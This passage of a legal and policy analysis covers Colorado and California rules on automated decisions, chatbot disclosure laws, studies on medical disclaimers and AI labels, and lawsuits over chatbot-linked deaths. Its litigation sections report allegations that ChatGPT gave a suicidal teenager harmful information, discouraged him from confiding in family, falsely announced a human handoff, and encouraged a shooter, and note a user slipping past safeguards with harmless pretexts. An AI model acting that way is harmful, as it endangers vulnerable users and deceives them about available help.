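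| Which factors lowered this applicant's score | Developer, unless the tool shows them |
| Training data and known limitations | Developer |

The 2026 act requires developers to give each deployer a description of the tool's intended uses, the categories of training data, the known limitations and instructions for human review. Developers must also provide the information the deployer reasonably needs for its notices. A developer can hold back trade secrets if it tells the deployer it is doing so.

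When an applicant asks for the tool's name, version and developer, and the data it used, the deployer has to answer only to the extent that the developer has supplied the information. If the deployer itself withholds a trade secret, it must tell the applicant. But the act doesn't clearly require it to say that the developer didn't supply some of the information, so the applicant might not know that the answer is incomplete.

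Developers can meet one of these duties with a public document. When they make an important update to a tool, they can describe the change in public release notes, as long as they directly notify every deployer that the notes are out. The direct notice is needed because an employer with 40 pieces of software can't be expected to check 40 websites for changes.

The act leaves a gap for general-purpose models. A developer must give deployers this documentation only if it marketed, configured, sold or licensed the tool for consequential decisions. If a small landlord pastes rental applications into a chatbot and asks it to rank them, in violation of its terms of use, the developer probably doesn't have to give the landlord any documentation. The landlord still has to tell rejected applicants what part the chatbot played, but may have only the model's system card to work from, which doesn't contain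 the reasons the model ranked a particular applicant low.

Colorado has also dropped a requirement for developers to tell deployers how they tested a system for performance and discrimination. The attorney general has considered restoring part of that requirement. Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm, reports that the office asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests and results, and how specifically they should describe their training data. The firm thinks stricter rules could help employers decide which tools to buy.

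### The draft rules

The legislature left the details of the notices to Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser. His department published draft rules on August 11, 2026, and a revised draft on October 6. The rules also cover the state's new chatbot law.

The August draft would have restored the requirement to give principal reasons. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a deployer that couldn't give them for a tool's adverse result would break the rules. An employer therefore couldn't use a tool for Colorado jobs if the vendor couldn't give reasons for individual results. The withdrawn federal guidance on credit had much the same effect on lenders. Another law firm, Seyfarth, warns that companies may need explanations of individual decisions, and records of where each piece of data came from, that their vendors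 don't currently supply.

It's debatable whether the attorney general can do this. The legislature considered the phrase "principal reasons" and removed it, which suggests it didn't want the requirement. But it also told the attorney general to clarify what the notices must contain and to make sure people receive "meaningful and understandable information". A description of the tool's role that didn't explain why the tool rated someone poorly would arguably not meet that standard.

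Thornhill was still asking for reasons specific to the decision after the October draft. The comment also distinguishes the factors behind a score from the employer's reasons for acting on it. A tool might give someone a low score because of a gap in their work history, while the recruiter rejects them for lacking a required licence.

#### Naming the sources of data

The October draft would require deployers to identify their sources of personal data by name, including data brokers, courts, social media companies, schools and former employers. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business federation, objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) and wants deployers to name only categories, such as "public records".

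Crenshaw points out that the act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of data, and argues that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This isn't very convincing, because a category and a source are different facts. "Criminal records" is a category, and the broker that supplied them is a source. Someone with a stranger's conviction on their record needs the broker's name to get it removed, just as a refused borrower needs the name of the credit bureau.

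Crenshaw's practical objection is better. Under the draft, a deployer would need to know where its vendors got their data, and where the vendors' own suppliers got it. A restaurant that buys background checks may not know. In some cases the deployer would also have 15 days to list every outside company that holds the relevant data. Crenshaw suggests requiring deployers to name only the company that gave them the data directly, and giving them 45 days to do it. The applicant would still have somewhere to start, but might have to trace the error through several more companies.

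#### Disclosing scores

The October draft treats a tool's final score, ranking or prediction as personal data that a person can request. Crenshaw objects that scores often come from proprietary models, and that people could use them to work out how a model operates and then manipulate its results. The Chamber favors disclosing the categories of data behind the score instead.

A single score reveals very little about a model. Someone who submitted thousands of slightly different applications could learn much more, but a company could watch for that. Lenders already have to disclose the credit scores they use when they refuse someone, and they still use credit scoring. The risk of exposing the model is more serious for scores that detect fraud, but the act already protects fraud prevention programmes from disclosures that would compromise them.

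Kyle Behm learned about his "red" score only because a friend told him. Under the October draft, a rejected applicant in Colorado could ask about their score. The act excludes scores from the right of correction, so the applicant couldn't demand a different one, but they could check the facts behind it and request a human review.

#### What counts as material influence

The dispute over material influence matters most, because a company whose tool doesn't materially influence a decision owes the person no notice. To count as a material influence under the act, the tool's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The August draft offered two standards. Both presumed material influence in certain circumstances and let the company rebut the presumption, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). The department chose the standard that companies would find easier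 to satisfy.

Under the October draft, the presumption applies if the output is about the person, the decision-maker looked at it, and it is consistent with the final decision. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation. Suppose a recruiter reads 1,000 applications carefully and would make the same decisions without the software. If the software agrees with 900 of them, the presumption covers all 900, although the software changed none. A more accurate tool would agree with the recruiter more often, so it would create more paperwork.

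This is a fair criticism of the presumption as a description of what happened, but a less persuasive objection to putting the burden of proof on the company. An applicant can't tell whether a recruiter agreed with the software or just obeyed it, while the employer can keep a record of what the recruiter read. People also tend to trust software too much, as did most of the doctors who missed errors in AI-written drafts. Unlike New York's law, Colorado's presumption would at least require a company to have some evidence ready if the attorney general asked.

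The draft may also exempt too many decisions from notice. A company can rebut the presumption by showing that it applied a fixed cut-off consistently, and Crenshaw wants simple "if-then" rules excluded altogether because they involve no discretion. But a simple rule can still use a false fact. The Australian welfare program that averaged people's incomes used simple arithmetic. Similarly, the applicant whose fourteen months became four would fail a twelve-month cut-off every time, and might get no notice because the rule was simple.

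Businesses have a stronger case for not giving notice when a tool doesn't assess individuals. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, gives the example of software that predicts a shop will need 40 workers on a shift. The forecast limits how many people get work but doesn't choose who they are. The October presumption seems to exclude such a tool, since its output isn't about any one person.

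The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay welcomed the draft rules as a positive step but think they are too weak overall. They told the department that deployers could use several provisions to avoid responsibility. New York's record gives them good reason to worry about this.

### Whether Colorado can enforce the law in January

The Colorado attorney general must adopt final rules by January 1, the day the law takes effect, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* (2026). The office planned to circulate a revised draft by September 23 but released it on October 6. The rules were still a draft at the public hearing on October 26.

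Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology companies, banks and other businesses complained about the schedule and about conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asks for at least twelve months after the final rules come out. The department has said only that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, and that statement isn't binding. The businesses have a point, because an employer can't ask a vendor for the right information until it knows what the notice must contain, and the vendor may then have to change its software.

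A court order gives companies more protection than that promise does. The order, which Scace (2026) dates to April 27 in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, followed a joint request from xAI and the attorney general. Under its terms, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the attorney general can't investigate or pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The order also covers any law that replaced the 2024 act in the same legislative session. Enforcement was still suspended on October 8, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

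The order doesn't change the law's effective date. But if the court ruled on January 20, for example, the attorney general could never act against a company for notices it failed to send before February 3. Nobody else could either, because the act doesn't let individuals sue over missing notices. They can still bring discrimination claims under other laws.

Enforcement may be light even after the order ends. Until 2030, a company generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave the department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need another 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days of work a week, to oversee employers, landlords, lenders and schools in a state of about six million people. From 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how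 many companies failed to fix their violations, which should help the public judge whether that staffing is enough.

### California's rules

California's privacy regulations on automated decision-making technology also take effect on January 1, 2027. In *A view from DC*, a comparison for privacy professionals, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) finds that California's rules give people more information than Colorado's but cover fewer decisions.

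California's rules apply only to businesses that earn more than about $28 million a year, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or make most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Colorado's rules have no minimum size and include nonprofits. California's rules also don't cover decisions about insurance or public benefits.

The biggest difference is how large a role software must play in a decision before the rules apply. California covers a tool only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. Its rules don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Suppose software ranks 1,000 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 50. Nobody has considered the other 950, so both states' rules probably apply to them. If the recruiter properly reviews all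 1,000 with the ranking in view, California's rules don't apply, but Colorado's might. A company therefore has a reason to add a human reviewer, which helps applicants if the reviewer really reads their applications but harms them if the review is only for show.

Californians who are covered get a much fuller notice at or before the time the business collects their data. It must explain which kinds of personal information affect the output, how the business uses the output, what part a human plays, and what happens to people who opt out. After a decision, they can ask how the tool processed their information and what result it produced. People in Colorado automatically get a notice after an adverse decision, while Californians have to know that they can ask. Many won't, but those who do ask should learn more than Colorado's statute guarantees.

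California also gives people more power to act on the advance notice. A business must let them opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. The regulations separately require businesses to assess the risks of using ADMT for significant decisions, a requirement Colorado has dropped, but they don't have to publish the assessments.

In hiring and admissions, a business doesn't have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess how well someone would perform, and if the tool works for that purpose without unlawfully discriminating. The business decides for itself whether its tool meets this standard, and rejected applicants have no easy way to check. A published bias audit like New York's would let applicants test part of the business's conclusion.

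## Warnings inside chatbot conversations

The Colorado and California rules on automated decisions apply when an organisation uses software to decide something about a person. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice makes the decision themselves, so nobody has to notify them afterwards. Bad advice can still do as much damage as a refusal. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

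If he is right, the moment of impact came when he read an answer and decided to wait. A useful warning would have told him that the answer was doubtful or that his symptoms needed a doctor. Other lawsuits concern people in distress who confided in a chatbot for weeks or months. The danger in such a conversation builds gradually, so there may be no single answer to attach a warning to. The person may also need somebody else to step in more than they need information.

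### What the laws require

| | California SB 243 | Colorado HB 26-1263 | EU AI Act, Article 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in May 2026, takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure duty has applied since August 2026 |
| Which chatbots | Companion chatbots | Chatbots open to the general public | AI systems meant to interact directly with people |
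| Telling users that it is AI | If a reasonable person would mistake it for a human, and always for known minors | Required, with extra disclosures for known minors | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious |
| Reminders | At least every three hours, for known minors | One of several options, for minors | Not specified |
| Suicide and self-harm | A protocol that includes referrals to crisis services | A protocol | Not covered |

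The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that gives human-like answers and can meet a user's social needs. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or office work, but ChatGPT has many other uses. Before the governor signed the bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring warned in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could cover even business assistants if people can also use them for company.

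The duty to reveal that a chatbot is AI mostly protects people who might otherwise think they are talking to a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the California law doesn't explain how to apply its reasonable person test, and suggests giving the notice even if most customers don't need it. That is sensible legal advice, but the notice probably wouldn't have helped the pastor, who presumably knew that ChatGPT was a machine but didn't know whether its answers were right.

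California's three-hour reminders reach fewer people than its legislators first planned. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version required a reminder for every user at the start of each conversation and every three hours after that. The final law requires reminders only for users the operator knows are minors. A 15-year-old who claims to be 18 may get none. Because the law counts continuous use, a minor who chats for an hour every evening may not get any either. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires reminders every three hours for adults as well.

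Colorado deals with the first of these gaps by making operators estimate users' ages. According to the state's fiscal note (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), operators can tell minors that they are talking to AI "persistently, repetitively, or responsively". That wording appears to allow a permanent label on the screen instead of a timed message. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) also lists limits on the product itself. For known minors, operators can't offer rewards for spending more time with the chatbot, and they must take technically feasible measures to stop it from simulating emotional dependence.

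SB 243 requires both public disclosure and notice to individual users. An operator must publish details of its suicide protocol on its website, and the chatbot must refer a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. In September 2026 California added SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that this law also allows lawsuits by children who suffer actual harm, or by parents on their behalf.

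### The disappearing medical disclaimer

None of these laws requires a chatbot to attach a warning to a medical answer. Colorado bars operators from claiming that their chatbot's output is equivalent to the services of certain licensed professionals, but a chatbot that makes no claim either way complies.

Models used to add such warnings fairly often without a law requiring them. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), by Sonali Sharma and colleagues, measured the decline. They gave successive models 500 medical questions and 1,500 medical images (mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin) and searched the answers for disclaimers.

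| Type of request | Earlier models | 2025 models |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 26.3% (2022) | 0.97% |
| Medical images | 19.6% (2023) | 1.05% |

Someone who asked 100 medical questions would have seen about 26 disclaimers from the 2022 models and one from the 2025 models. The figures stop in 2025, several generations of models ago, so the rate may have changed since. The study also counted only what the models wrote, which leaves out notices such as the permanent line near ChatGPT's text box warning that it can make mistakes.

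It's unclear how much patients lost when the disclaimers disappeared. Models were also getting better at medicine, and a warning on every correct answer would probably have taught people to skip it, as they do with consent requests. Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in all medical output, adapted to the type of question and the severity of the case. Adapting them is the more promising part of the proposal. "I am not a doctor" appears at the right time, but it is an aggregate disclosure, equally true of a good answer and a dangerous one. If a user describes sudden breathlessness, a warning that it needs emergency care applies to them specifically, and they can act on it.

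### Whether an AI label changes minds

Labelling text as AI-written doesn't necessarily make people more sceptical of it. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about policies such as paying college athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an AI had written the message, others saw one saying a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The messages shifted support for the policies by almost 10 percentage points on average. The labels didn't significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was. More than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it, so people missing the label can't explain the result.

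Another part of Article 50 requires organisations to label AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. On this evidence, the label would do little to protect readers from a persuasive argument, though they may well deserve to know who or what wrote an article.

Medical advice seems to be different. In two experiments published in 2024 with 2,280 participants, Moritz Reis and colleagues presented the same answers to medical questions as coming from a doctor, an AI or a doctor using AI. People rated the answers as less reliable and less empathetic if they thought AI was involved. One plausible reason is that readers can weigh a political argument for themselves, whereas patients have to rely more on whoever is giving the advice. However, the answers were the same in every group,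 so the label lowered trust in good advice too. The label also can't have this effect on people who chose to ask a chatbot, since they already know the source.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A chatbot comes closer to situated disclosure when it expresses doubt about a specific answer. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues published an experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. Some of the participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that wasn't statistically significant.

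Hedging helps users only if a chatbot hedges more often on wrong answers than on correct ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 100 wrong. If it hedges on every answer, users learn no more than they would from a published error rate of 10%. If it hedges on 150 answers, including 70 of the wrong ones, 47% of the hedged answers are wrong, compared with 3.5% of the rest. Users then know which answers to check, although 30 wrong answers still have no warning.

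Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people tend to overestimate how accurate a model's answers are. Longer explanations increased people's confidence even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

General warnings seem to work less well. In another 2025 study, Jessica Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities from pictures, first alone and then with AI advice. The researchers tried several ways to discourage blind trust, including adding a disclaimer and highlighting uncertain passages. These measures reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to rely on the AI. Someone who becomes suspicious of all AI advice also rejects more of the correct advice.

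All these experiments used either short tasks with a correct answer or a single message, so their results don't transfer easily to a person who has talked to the same chatbot every night for six months.

### When a reminder might hurt

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and technology, argue in a 2026 article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* that many users confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip about them. They dispute the assumption, made by lawmakers who require reminders, that people get too attached to chatbots partly because they forget what they are talking to. Reminding these users of what they already know may not weaken the attachment, and it might make an isolated person feel worse by telling them that their main source of comfort can't really care about them.

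In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, published in 2025, Matan Rubin and colleagues gave people AI-written replies to their emotional experiences. People found the same replies more empathetic and supportive if they believed a human had written them. Reminding lonely users that they are talking to an AI could therefore take away some of the comfort, which might push them towards other people or leave them with less support than before.

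Laestadius and Campos-Castillo draw on earlier research about attachment and didn't test three-hourly reminders on distressed users. They want more research into when and how to remind people, which is a better response than dropping reminders. Someone who has begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious may need the reminder that would upset someone else. California's notice for minors also includes advice to take a break, which could help even users who understand what the chatbot is. A fixed timer reminds all these users on the same schedule, and will sometimes go off in the middle of a crisis.

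### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes two claims for failure to warn, one for negligence and one for strict liability. Under strict liability, a company can be liable for not warning of a risk it knew or could have known about, even if it was otherwise careful. The parents also claim that ChatGPT's design was defective.

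#### What OpenAI had published

Adam was using GPT-4o. A passage on emotional reliance in OpenAI's August 2024 system card for the model reported that some early testers had used language suggesting a bond with it, and that people might come to need less human contact. OpenAI planned to study this further. The parents of a teenager who had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork had little reason to look for this passage, and it didn't cover what might happen when such a user became suicidal.

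On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The company also said it hoped to improve its safeguards, for example by making it easier for users to reach emergency services. A parent who knew about the weakness could have limited how long a child spent with the chatbot, but the post came more than four months after the Raines' son died.

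In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users, or about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. It also reported that an updated model behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. These figures could help a parent or a regulator judge the product, but they are of little use to a person in distress.

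#### What Adam saw

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also says he got around its safeguards by giving harmless reasons for his questions, had been suicidal for years before using ChatGPT, and broke the terms of use. His parents allege that ChatGPT also gave him harmful information and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They say OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did nothing about them.

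Both accounts of what ChatGPT wrote could be true, because a chatbot can tell someone to call a helpline and then undermine that advice a few messages later. In Stevens v. Parke, Davis (1973), the California Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's heavy promotion of an antibiotic could cancel out its printed warnings. A court could reason the same way about a chatbot that gave accurate referrals but, in other messages, encouraged the user to keep talking to it instead.

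The number of referrals is also a poor measure of safety. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, and the state will post the data online. If OpenAI's count is right, one user like Adam would add more than 100 to that total. A high number could mean that the chatbot reliably detects people in crisis, or that the same people keep coming back without getting help. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users in crisis they missed.

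If the parents' account of the monitoring is right, the most important information never reached anyone who could have helped. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent when its system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. Such an alert meets the test for situated disclosure better than another message to the teenager would, because a parent can act on it. The alert works only if the family has linked the accounts, and some teenagers may have good reasons not to want their parents to know.

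#### The courts so far

In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate 12 wrongful death lawsuits against OpenAI, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The judge paused the cases until a trial judge could take over. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists Raine among the cases. Coordination settles how the courts will handle the lawsuits, but not whether a disclosure in a system card matters or whether 100 referrals were an adequate warning. On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

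A federal judge has allowed a lawsuit against OpenAI by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, to continue alongside a related state case. The estate claims, among other things, that OpenAI failed to warn of ChatGPT's risks. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge doubted the state case would resolve every issue in the federal one. The judge did not decide whether the claims are true.

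An earlier case against Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, went a little further. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. According to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech, that product liability law doesn't apply to a service or to ideas, and that it had no legal duty to the boy. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed. The Tech Justice Law Project, which supported Garcia, says the judge found that the chatbot's outputs aren't protected speech, but the judge only declined to treat them as speech at that stage. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the warnings were good enough.

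Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes that courts have declined to treat the First Amendment as a complete defence to failure-to-warn claims, but that companies can still contest duty, injury and causation. Causation may be the hardest part for the Raines, who would have to show that a better warning would probably have changed what happened. That is difficult to prove for a warning to a suicidal teenager who, by OpenAI's account, had already seen many referrals. It may be easier to prove for a warning to his parents, who could have supervised his use or taken the app away.

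#### A message about help that never came

A notice in the conversation can also be false. McGuireWoods (2025) describes a related lawsuit by the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died by suicide after a four-hour exchange with ChatGPT. They allege that ChatGPT displayed a safety message about handing the conversation to a human, but that no human was there and the chatbot carried on. If that is true, the message was worse than no notice, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it. An accurate account of the system's limits on OpenAI's website wouldn't have corrected that belief in time.

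### Public promises as evidence

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), they mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about its products, particularly to parents. The states cite, among other things, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings that OpenAI claimed for its app. They also accuse it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". The cases are at an early stage.

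The states are using OpenAI's public statements against it, much as the FTC used Flo Health's privacy policy. That could give companies a reason to make more modest claims. An honest age rating is a general disclosure that helps parents who see it before installing an app, while they can still choose something else. It can't warn them when a conversation turns dangerous a year later.

Some of the people at risk never use the chatbot. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company replied that it had no means of knowing his plans and didn't owe anyone a warning that might have stopped the attack. A message on the gunman's screen wouldn't have informed the students. Only the police or the university could have acted on a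 warning, and OpenAI would first have had to recognise the danger in a private conversation.
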